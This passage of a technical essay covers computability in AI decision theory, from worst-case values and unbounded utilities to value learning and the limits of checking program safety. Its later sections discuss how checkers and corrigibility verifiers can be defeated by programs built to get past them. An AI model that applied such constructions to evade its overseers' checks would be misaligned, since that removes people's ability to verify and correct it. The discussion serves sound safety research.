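Here ν(u ≥ b) is the weight ν gives to histories with utility at least b. This weight includes the probability missing after x only if every continuation of x has utility at least b. If ν is a probability measure, the integral is the ordinary expected utility. If ν is a semimeasure of the kind considered here and the utility is bounded, the integral is the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes this lowest value.

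Consider the semimeasure that loses half its probability before the first symbol and then behaves like a fair coin. Let the utility of a history be the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are its symbols. In the worst case, the missing half all goes to the history of endless 0s, which is worth 0. The other half has an average utility of 1/2, so the integral is 1/4.

Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 11 connects this rule to the recursive value. If the possible rewards form a finite set of nonnegative numbers that includes 0, the recursive value of a policy equals the Choquet integral of its total discounted reward. The worst continuation of any history then gives reward 0 forever, so like death, it adds nothing to the total.

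The rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2, so the theorem does not apply. If the agent always chooses action 2, the probability that it is still receiving rewards at step t is 2⁻ᵗ, and these rewards are 2. Otherwise the worst case is a reward of 1. The expected reward at step t is therefore 2 · 2⁻ᵗ + 1 · (1 − 2⁻ᵗ) = 1 + 2⁻ᵗ, and the value is

Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ(1 + 2⁻ᵗ) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

The agent now prefers the risky action, because its worst possible outcome yields the same as the safe action. The table compares this treatment of missing probability with the others, including Solomonoff's normalisation, under which action 2 always yields 2.

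| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| only endless histories count (iterative value) | 1 | 0 |
| death (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
| worst case, with possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers both worst-case values by 3, so the agent's preference stays the same. This is an advantage of the worst-case rule over the death reading. But the worst-case rule depends on which rewards we list as possible. If we add 0 to the list, the value of always choosing action 2 falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe action, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

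### What the worst case does for computability

Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, then a policy's worst-case value is lower semicomputable whenever the semimeasure that the policy and environment produce together is lower semicomputable (Theorem 16). Under the same assumptions on utility, the best worst-case value that any policy attains is lower semicomputable if the environment is.

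A program can approximate the probability of each finite history from below and, with finitely many actions and observations, can do the same for the worst utility that could follow that history. This worst utility never falls as the history gets longer, so giving more probability to longer histories never lowers the value. The program's estimate of the value therefore never falls as these approximations improve.

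Under the death reading, the value may not be lower semicomputable if rewards can be negative. If the next reward is −1, a higher probability of receiving it lowers the value. When all rewards are negative or 0, rising approximations to the probabilities give falling approximations to the value, so the value is upper semicomputable but typically not lower semicomputable. When rewards have both signs, the approximations to the value may rise or fall. Under the worst-case rule, we can add a constant to make a bounded utility nonnegative, then subtract it from the result. For discounted rewards with computable weights, the value therefore remains lower semicomputable even if some rewards are negative.

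This advantage barely helps an agent choose an action. To compare two actions, the agent needs both upper and lower bounds on their values, and Leike and Hutter's limit-computable ε-optimal policy requires only a limit-computable value. Wyeth and Hutter point out that lower bounds are useful elsewhere, for example in proving the convergence of AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computation time.

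Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that ignorance justifies pessimism, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise the semimeasure instead. In his essay, Wyeth sees no obvious reason to assume the worst, but he notes that the universal prior gives some weight to the worst case if a program can find the worst continuation of a simple history. A short program can then behave as expected up to that point and produce the worst continuation afterwards. The same argument applies to the best continuation if a program can find it, so the argument supports attention to both extremes rather than pessimism.

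### Utilities without an optimal policy

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. In their example, the agent can act or wait at each step. If it first acts at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t without discounting, and if it never acts, it receives 0. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, so no policy is optimal, and an agent that keeps waiting for this reason receives 0. Some policies are still ε-optimal. For example, a policy that acts at the first opportunity from step 101 on is always within 0.01 of the supremum of attainable values.

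An optimal policy exists if the utility function is bounded and upper semicontinuous, which is a weaker condition than continuity. Upper semicontinuity means that when a sequence of histories approaches a history h, the utility of h is at least as high as any value that their utilities approach. To prove that an optimal policy exists, we take a sequence of policies whose values approach the best attainable. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies agree on what to do first, infinitely many of those also agree on what to do after each possible first observation, and so on. This gives a limit policy, which is optimal under these conditions. The example violates upper semicontinuity because "first act at step t" approaches "never act" as t grows, and its utility approaches 1, but never acting is worth 0.

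Lower semicontinuity, the other half of continuity, would rule out upward jumps in utility, but these do not prevent an optimal policy from existing. If the agent prefers that the button is never pressed, its utility jumps up in the limit as the press comes later and later, and never pressing it is optimal. Upper semicontinuity is not necessary for an optimal policy either. In the procrastination paradox, utility drops in the limit, yet pressing the button on the first day is optimal. The agent there has no optimal policy only if it gains something by delaying.

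### Unbounded utilities

Expected utility may not exist if the utility function is unbounded. Suppose the observations are 0s and 1s, and the utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or 0 if no 0 ever comes. If the agent believes the observations are fair coin tosses, its expected utility is 1. If it uses a prior like Solomonoff's, its expected utility is infinite.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives the general result for an agent that gives an input to an unknown function and cares about the output. If the agent's prior gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the data, the expected values of a computable utility function converge if and only if the utility function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that interact with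 an environment forever.

The later theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the prior must give every computable environment a positive probability, and a program must be able to calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's program. The bound need not mean anything for programs that get stuck. Second, the utility function must be computably unbounded from above, which means that for any number m, a program can find a finite history that guarantees a utility above m. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is always undefined.

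The proof uses B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Otherwise there would be a constant c such that B(n) never exceeds f(n) + c. But we could then write a program that finds its own number m on the list and prints f(m) + c + 1, so B(m) would exceed f(m) + c, which is a contradiction.

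For each program k that prints a number b and stops, there is an environment that runs the program and then produces b 1s followed by endless 0s, whatever the agent does. This environment has utility b and prior probability at least p(k), where p is computable and positive. Let f(n) be the largest of 1/p(1), …, 1/p(n). One of the first n programs, say program k, prints B(n). Whenever B(n) exceeds f(n), the environment for program k contributes at least p(k) · B(n) > 1 to the expected utility. Infinitely many environments contribute more than 1 in this way, so the sum has no finite value.

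More data does not help as long as high utilities remain possible, because we can make each of these environments begin by reproducing the history so far. In the online discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, someone proposed a counterexample that used a hand-picked set of possible worlds. A reply pointed out that the theorem requires every computable hypothesis that fits the data to have positive probability.

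De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function, and another is to consider fewer hypotheses. An uncomputable utility function can also work, even if it is unbounded. For example, de Blanc notes that every policy has finite expected utility if the utility of a sequence of observations is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Finally, the utility could depend on something other than the agent's observations. De Blanc says that restricting it to observations is perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption, because people care about their family and friends, not just about their perceptions of them.

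The theorem does not apply to agents with a computable prior, since such a prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. A computable agent can therefore have an unbounded utility function and finite expected utilities, as in the fair-coin example. But if the agent tries to approach the universal prior by adding more and more hypotheses, its expected utility in that example grows without limit. An agent whose utility function is computable on histories over a finite alphabet avoids this problem, because every such function is bounded.

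## What if the right values can only be approached in the limit?

Suppose an agent can choose between two options. Option A pays 1 if a given program never halts and 0 if it does, while option B always pays 1/2. To estimate A's value, the agent can guess 1 while it runs the program and switch to 0 if the program halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up right for every program, so the value of A is limit-computable. But it is not computable, because knowing it to within 1/4 would reveal whether the program halts.

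The difficulty is that the agent must handle every program. For a single program, A is worth either 0 or 1, so either an agent that always chose A or one that always chose B would be right about it, if only by luck.

### Choosing once

Suppose the agent is itself a program and must commit to A or B after some finite time, whatever program it faces. It cannot always be right, because its choices would then solve the halting problem. We can also write a program on which it chooses wrongly. This program simulates the agent's decision about the program's own text. If the agent chooses A, the program halts and the agent gets 0 instead of 1/2. If the agent chooses B, the program loops forever and the agent gets 1/2 instead of 1. The agent chooses wrongly on infinitely many programs, since otherwise we could store the right choices for all of them in a table and solve the halting problem.

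Tossing a fair coin reduces the worst expected loss from 1/2 to 1/4. No computable agent can guarantee less, because a program can estimate the probability that the agent will choose A, then halt if the estimate is at least 1/2. This makes the agent's expected loss at least 1/4, apart from a small estimation error.

### Choosing again every day

Now suppose the agent can change its choice every day. It holds A until the program halts, then switches to B. If the program halts on day 1,000, the agent is wrong until then and right after that. If the program never halts, the agent is never wrong. In both cases the agent eventually settles on the right choice, but no program can calculate in general when its mistakes will end.

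The value of this guarantee depends on how the agent weights different days. If day t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, an agent that is wrong for the first 20 days has lost all but a millionth of the total value. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, being wrong for even 20 billion days does not reduce its utility. But long-run average reward is not even a limit-computable utility.

Probabilities help an agent that must choose once. Suppose it will face the n-th program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It watches the program for t steps, then chooses B if the program has halted and A if it is still running. The agent is wrong only if the program halts later, and a long enough wait makes the probability of this as small as we like. But no program can compute a long enough wait for every error probability we might set, because we could use such a program to compute H, the number that encodes the halting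 problem. We would run the first programs on the list for that long and add up the probabilities of those that halted.

Some priors do make the wait computable. For example, if programs that halt after step t have a total probability of at most 1/t, then 1,000 steps are enough for a tolerance of 0.001. But a computable prior of this kind must rule out some programs in advance by giving them probability 0. Otherwise, any program with probability p that was still running after 1/p steps would never halt, and we could solve the halting problem.

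### What each grade guarantees

The same reasoning applies to any option whose value the agent can only approximate. Suppose the alternative has a known value c, like the 1/2 in the example.

| Value of the uncertain option | If the agent chooses once | If the agent can keep revising |
|---|---|---|
| computable | it can get within ε of the best, for any ε > 0 | the same |
| lower semicomputable | it can confirm that the option is better than c, but not always that it is worse | it switches at most once and ends up right |
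| upper semicomputable | it can confirm that the option is worse than c, but not always that it is better | it switches at most once and ends up right |
| limit-computable | it may be unable to confirm either | it can settle within ε of the best after finitely many switches |
| not limit-computable | it may be unable to confirm either | for some options, it may never settle on a good choice |

In every row, the agent can guarantee itself c by taking the alternative. If the other option's value is lower semicomputable, the agent can start with the alternative and switch only when the lower bound exceeds c, so it never ends up with less than c. This protection depends on knowing c, because if both values are only lower semicomputable, the option with the higher current bound may be the worse one. For limit-computable values, the tolerance ε again keeps the agent from switching forever.

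### Values defined by a process

Several proposals for AI systems define an agent's values as the outcome of a long process of learning or reflection. How computable those values are depends on whether and how the process ends.

If the process eventually stops and outputs a program for a utility function, then that utility function is computable, because we can run the process to the end, however long it takes, and use the result. But if the designers add a default utility function in case the process never stops, the agent faces option A again, with the process in place of the program. It can use the default until the process stops, but it may never be able to confirm that the default is right.

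A process that never stops can still produce a sequence of computable utility functions. If the n-th revision changes no history's utility by more than 2⁻ⁿ, the first 20 revisions determine the limit to within a millionth, and the limit is computable. Without such a bound, the limit may not be computable. For example, suppose the n-th function is 1 if the agent presses a button by day n and 0 otherwise. Each function is computable, but their limit, which is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise, is only lower semicomputable. If the revisions converge with no known bound and can both raise and lower utilities, the limit is only limit-computable. If they do not converge, the agent has no limit to pursue.

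Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should be uncertain about its own utility function. For each possible history up to a fixed horizon, the agent weights the candidate utility functions by how probable each one is given that history. It then maximises the weighted average, without waiting for any process to finish. If the utilities are bounded, and the utilities, weights and history probabilities are all computable, then the expected utility of each action is computable too. With the universal prior, these expected utilities are in general only limit-computable. If Dewey's agent gives probability 0.6 to the program never halting, option A is worth 0.6 to it, so it can choose A straight away. The program that does the opposite still defeats this agent, because the agent is computable and commits to a choice.

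Paul Christiano's formal indirect normativity (2012) defines the utility function as what a person would write down after a very long, idealised deliberation with vast computing power. The deliberation must end to produce an output, but however soon it ends, the definition may be only limit-computable. This is because Christiano uses a universal prior over programs to pick out the simulated person from recorded data about a real one, and conditional probabilities under that prior are only limit-computable. The person could also choose to write down an uncomputable utility function. The agent is meant to reason about the likely result of this process without running it.

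Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is the set of wishes that people would share if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. The proposal is informal and gives no algorithm or stopping rule, so it does not determine a grade of computability. If the extrapolation stops as soon as people's wishes agree closely enough, and they do eventually agree, the result is computable. If the right values are instead the limit of ever longer reflection, it may be impossible to tell at any finite stage that people's wishes have stopped changing.

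Abram Demski suggests that people may never finish refining their values. They might keep reconciling different ways of describing what matters, as a logical inductor keeps revising its prices. The resulting values would be limit-computable if each stage is computable and the revisions converge. Demski would require such an agent only to keep its total losses within a bound, not to be optimal, and would rely on human judgement to catch endless delay. If people look at the agent's behaviour and conclude that it should press the button now, it should. Vanessa Kosoy sees no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should settle how people reconcile their values. She would model human preferences as changing over time and have the AI learn how they change. How people refine their values then becomes an empirical question, but someone must still decide which stage of a person's preferences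 the agent should serve.

An agent can also use an error bound to decide when to stop refining its values and act. Suppose the expected loss from acting on imperfect values is 2⁻ᵗ after t days of reflection, and each day of delay adds 0.01 to the loss. The seventh day would reduce the expected loss from imperfect values by only about 0.008, so the agent should act after six days. If the values are only limit-computable, the agent may have no such formula. It must then estimate how much its values would change with further reflection, and that estimate may be wrong.

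### Inferring values from choices

We could try to infer the values from someone's preferences instead of specifying them. Lopez-Wild's theorem shows how a program can compute a utility function from a complete preference relation. That program has access to lists of whole regions of gambles, each covering infinitely many comparisons, whereas an observer of real choices sees only finitely many.

A finite number of answers can be enough if we already know a lot about the utility function. Suppose the histories are binary, utilities range from 0 to 1, and the first ten symbols determine the utility to within 0.001. For each of the 1,024 possible beginnings, we can ask the person to compare a history that starts that way with mixtures of the best and worst histories. Each answer halves the range of possible utilities, so seven answers narrow it to 1/128. About 7,000 answers therefore determine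 the whole utility function to within 0.01.

Without a known horizon, no finite number of answers gives an error bound. We can always find a beginning that belongs to none of the histories mentioned so far and change the utility of every history that starts that way. The new function is also computable and fits all the answers, but it can differ from the old one by any amount. Similarly, by Richter and Wong's theorem, some computable utility function explains any finite set of consistent purchases by a consumer, but many others do too.

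Even a complete policy, which determines what the agent would do after every history, may not reveal its utility function. As Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. She argues that behaviour can still reveal something about goals. She proposes scoring a candidate utility function by taking the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the agent's under that function, then subtracting the length of the shortest program for the function itself. The contrived function scores close to 0, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing the policy. No program can calculate these scores in general, since shortest program lengths are uncomputable. Kosoy expects a realistic version to take running time into account.

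Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions, then near any history one function is a rescaled version of the other. The discussion of the article produced two counterexamples. In the first, the functions differ only after an action the agent never takes. In the second, the functions are 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of times a particular observation occurs before any other. Under a suitable prior, the same policy is best for both, because both reward a longer run. But near the history where the run never ends, no formula au + b turns one function, u, into the other. Comparisons between gambles would distinguish them, because such comparisons show how much better one outcome is than another. Kosoy now regards the conjecture as false, although other versions might be true.

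### Can a program check another program's goal?

No general method can determine from a program's text whether it pursues the right goal. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether another program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks separately whether a checker can confirm that a program breaks a rule and whether it can confirm that the program keeps it. If the rule is never to perform a forbidden operation, we can confirm every violation by running the program until it performs the operation. But no checker can certify every program that obeys the rule without also certifying some that don't. For example, a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one,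 is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the rule is to answer every request eventually, a checker cannot always confirm a violation, because a late answer may still come, or compliance, because the program may fail to answer the next request.

A checker that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe program only slightly longer than itself. Pérez-Acle describes such a program, which searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying this program would make it unsafe, so the checker cannot certify it, the search never ends, and the program is safe. An agent that takes option A only when it has a proof that a program never halts has the same weakness. It gets only 1/2 on a program that searches for such a proof about itself and halts if it finds one.

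*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the argument to language models that can run code. Its example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program halts, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe on a given input only if the harmless program never halts.

Even given these theorems, a powerful system can be predictable in the ways that matter. A computer that can run any program but has no network connection will never send an email, and we can know this without predicting anything else it does. This limits the argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which concludes from the halting problem and Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that restricted systems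 may be easy to verify. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. Hard cases therefore matter most when the program's author, human or AI, has a reason to get past the checker.

### Restricting the programs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, conclude that designers should build systems only from operations already proved to preserve the desired property, rather than try to align arbitrary programs after the fact. They would also require every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a simple design in which a judge function examines each output of a program that always halts, and the system replaces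 any output that fails with a dummy output that passes. All outputs then pass by construction, but someone still has to write a judge function that captures what people want. Melo and colleagues also stress that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but does not ensure that the system is aligned or that checking it is practical.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this only helps with one fixed system at a time. No program can decide in general whether a property holds for all finite configurations of hardware, or whether the property will survive a system's next change to its own code. The reply is fair if the guarantee has to cover arbitrary successors, but Melo and colleagues propose to restrict which systems anyone builds. Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that lasting certification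 is possible only once a system's behaviour stops changing. Suppose each new version of a program prints one more digit of π than the last and does nothing else. The program's behaviour never stops changing, but we can prove that no version will perform a forbidden operation.

Corrigibility roughly requires that an agent let people correct it and shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate this requirement. Nayebi also claims that for a short enough horizon, a fast randomised program can decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly 0. That would be surprising, because an agent could assign random values to the variables of a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. The probability of a violation is then 0 exactly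 when no values make the formula true, and most complexity theorists doubt that any fast program can decide this in every case. Sampling can still show that violations are rare.

A restricted class also makes it possible to check how well a program serves a given utility function. If the program always responds, and the environment and the utility function are computable, a checker can calculate values up to a horizon, as before, to distinguish a program within 0.01 of the best attainable value from one that falls short by more than 0.02. No checker can always confirm that a program will respond at every step, but designers can ensure that it does by setting a time limit on each step. But the check covers only what the program achieves in that environment, and many other utility functions may explain the same behaviour.

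### Limits that come sooner

Real agents run out of time and data long before they reach the limits of computability. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy points out that limiting the running time of the programs in AIXI's prior usually makes the agent computable but still far too slow. Even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses, approximating the best policy is NP-hard if some mistakes are irreversible, so probably no fast program can do it in every case.

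Checking programs is similar. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for 2ᵐ steps without a violation, it has begun to repeat itself and will never commit one. Whether it ever commits a violation is therefore decidable, but checking a program with 300 bits of memory this way could take more than 10⁹⁰ steps. Franco and Gershenson show that when an agent's context and running time are limited, checking its safety is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. The relevant result for them is that verifying neural networks is NP-hard.

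The difficulty of a question can depend heavily on the time limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers neural networks only four units wide that run repeatedly on their own output. Approximating the worst output is NP-hard if the number of steps is at most about the length of the problem's description. If the limit is written in binary, it can be exponentially larger, and the problem is NEXP-hard, which is much harder. With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

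An agent runs into resource limits first, but the diagonal argument applies to them too. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 if a program does not halt within a million steps, and the agent has to choose after far fewer. The program can simulate the agent's decision, then halt before the million steps are up if the agent chooses A and keep running past them otherwise. By a similar argument, Pérez-Acle proves that, given an efficient way to simulate programs, a checker that is always right about what programs do within T steps must take about T steps on some of them. A faster checker has to make mistakes or leave some cases undecided.

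A verifier can be limited by its data even when it has unlimited computing power. Agarwal considers systems that output 1 for inputs above a threshold and 0 below it, and counts a system as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs on every test unless some test input falls between those numbers. This limit applies only to verifiers that test the system from outside, although Agarwal presents it as a limit on every fast verifier. A verifier that can read the code can look up the threshold.

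Sometimes an agent has no code to read. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent receives a reward only after it enters a random password. The environment has a short description, just a few rules and the password. But if the password has 40 bits and each attempt takes one second, finding it takes about 17,000 years on average. A halting oracle would not help, because the agent learns from each failed attempt only that one guess was wrong.
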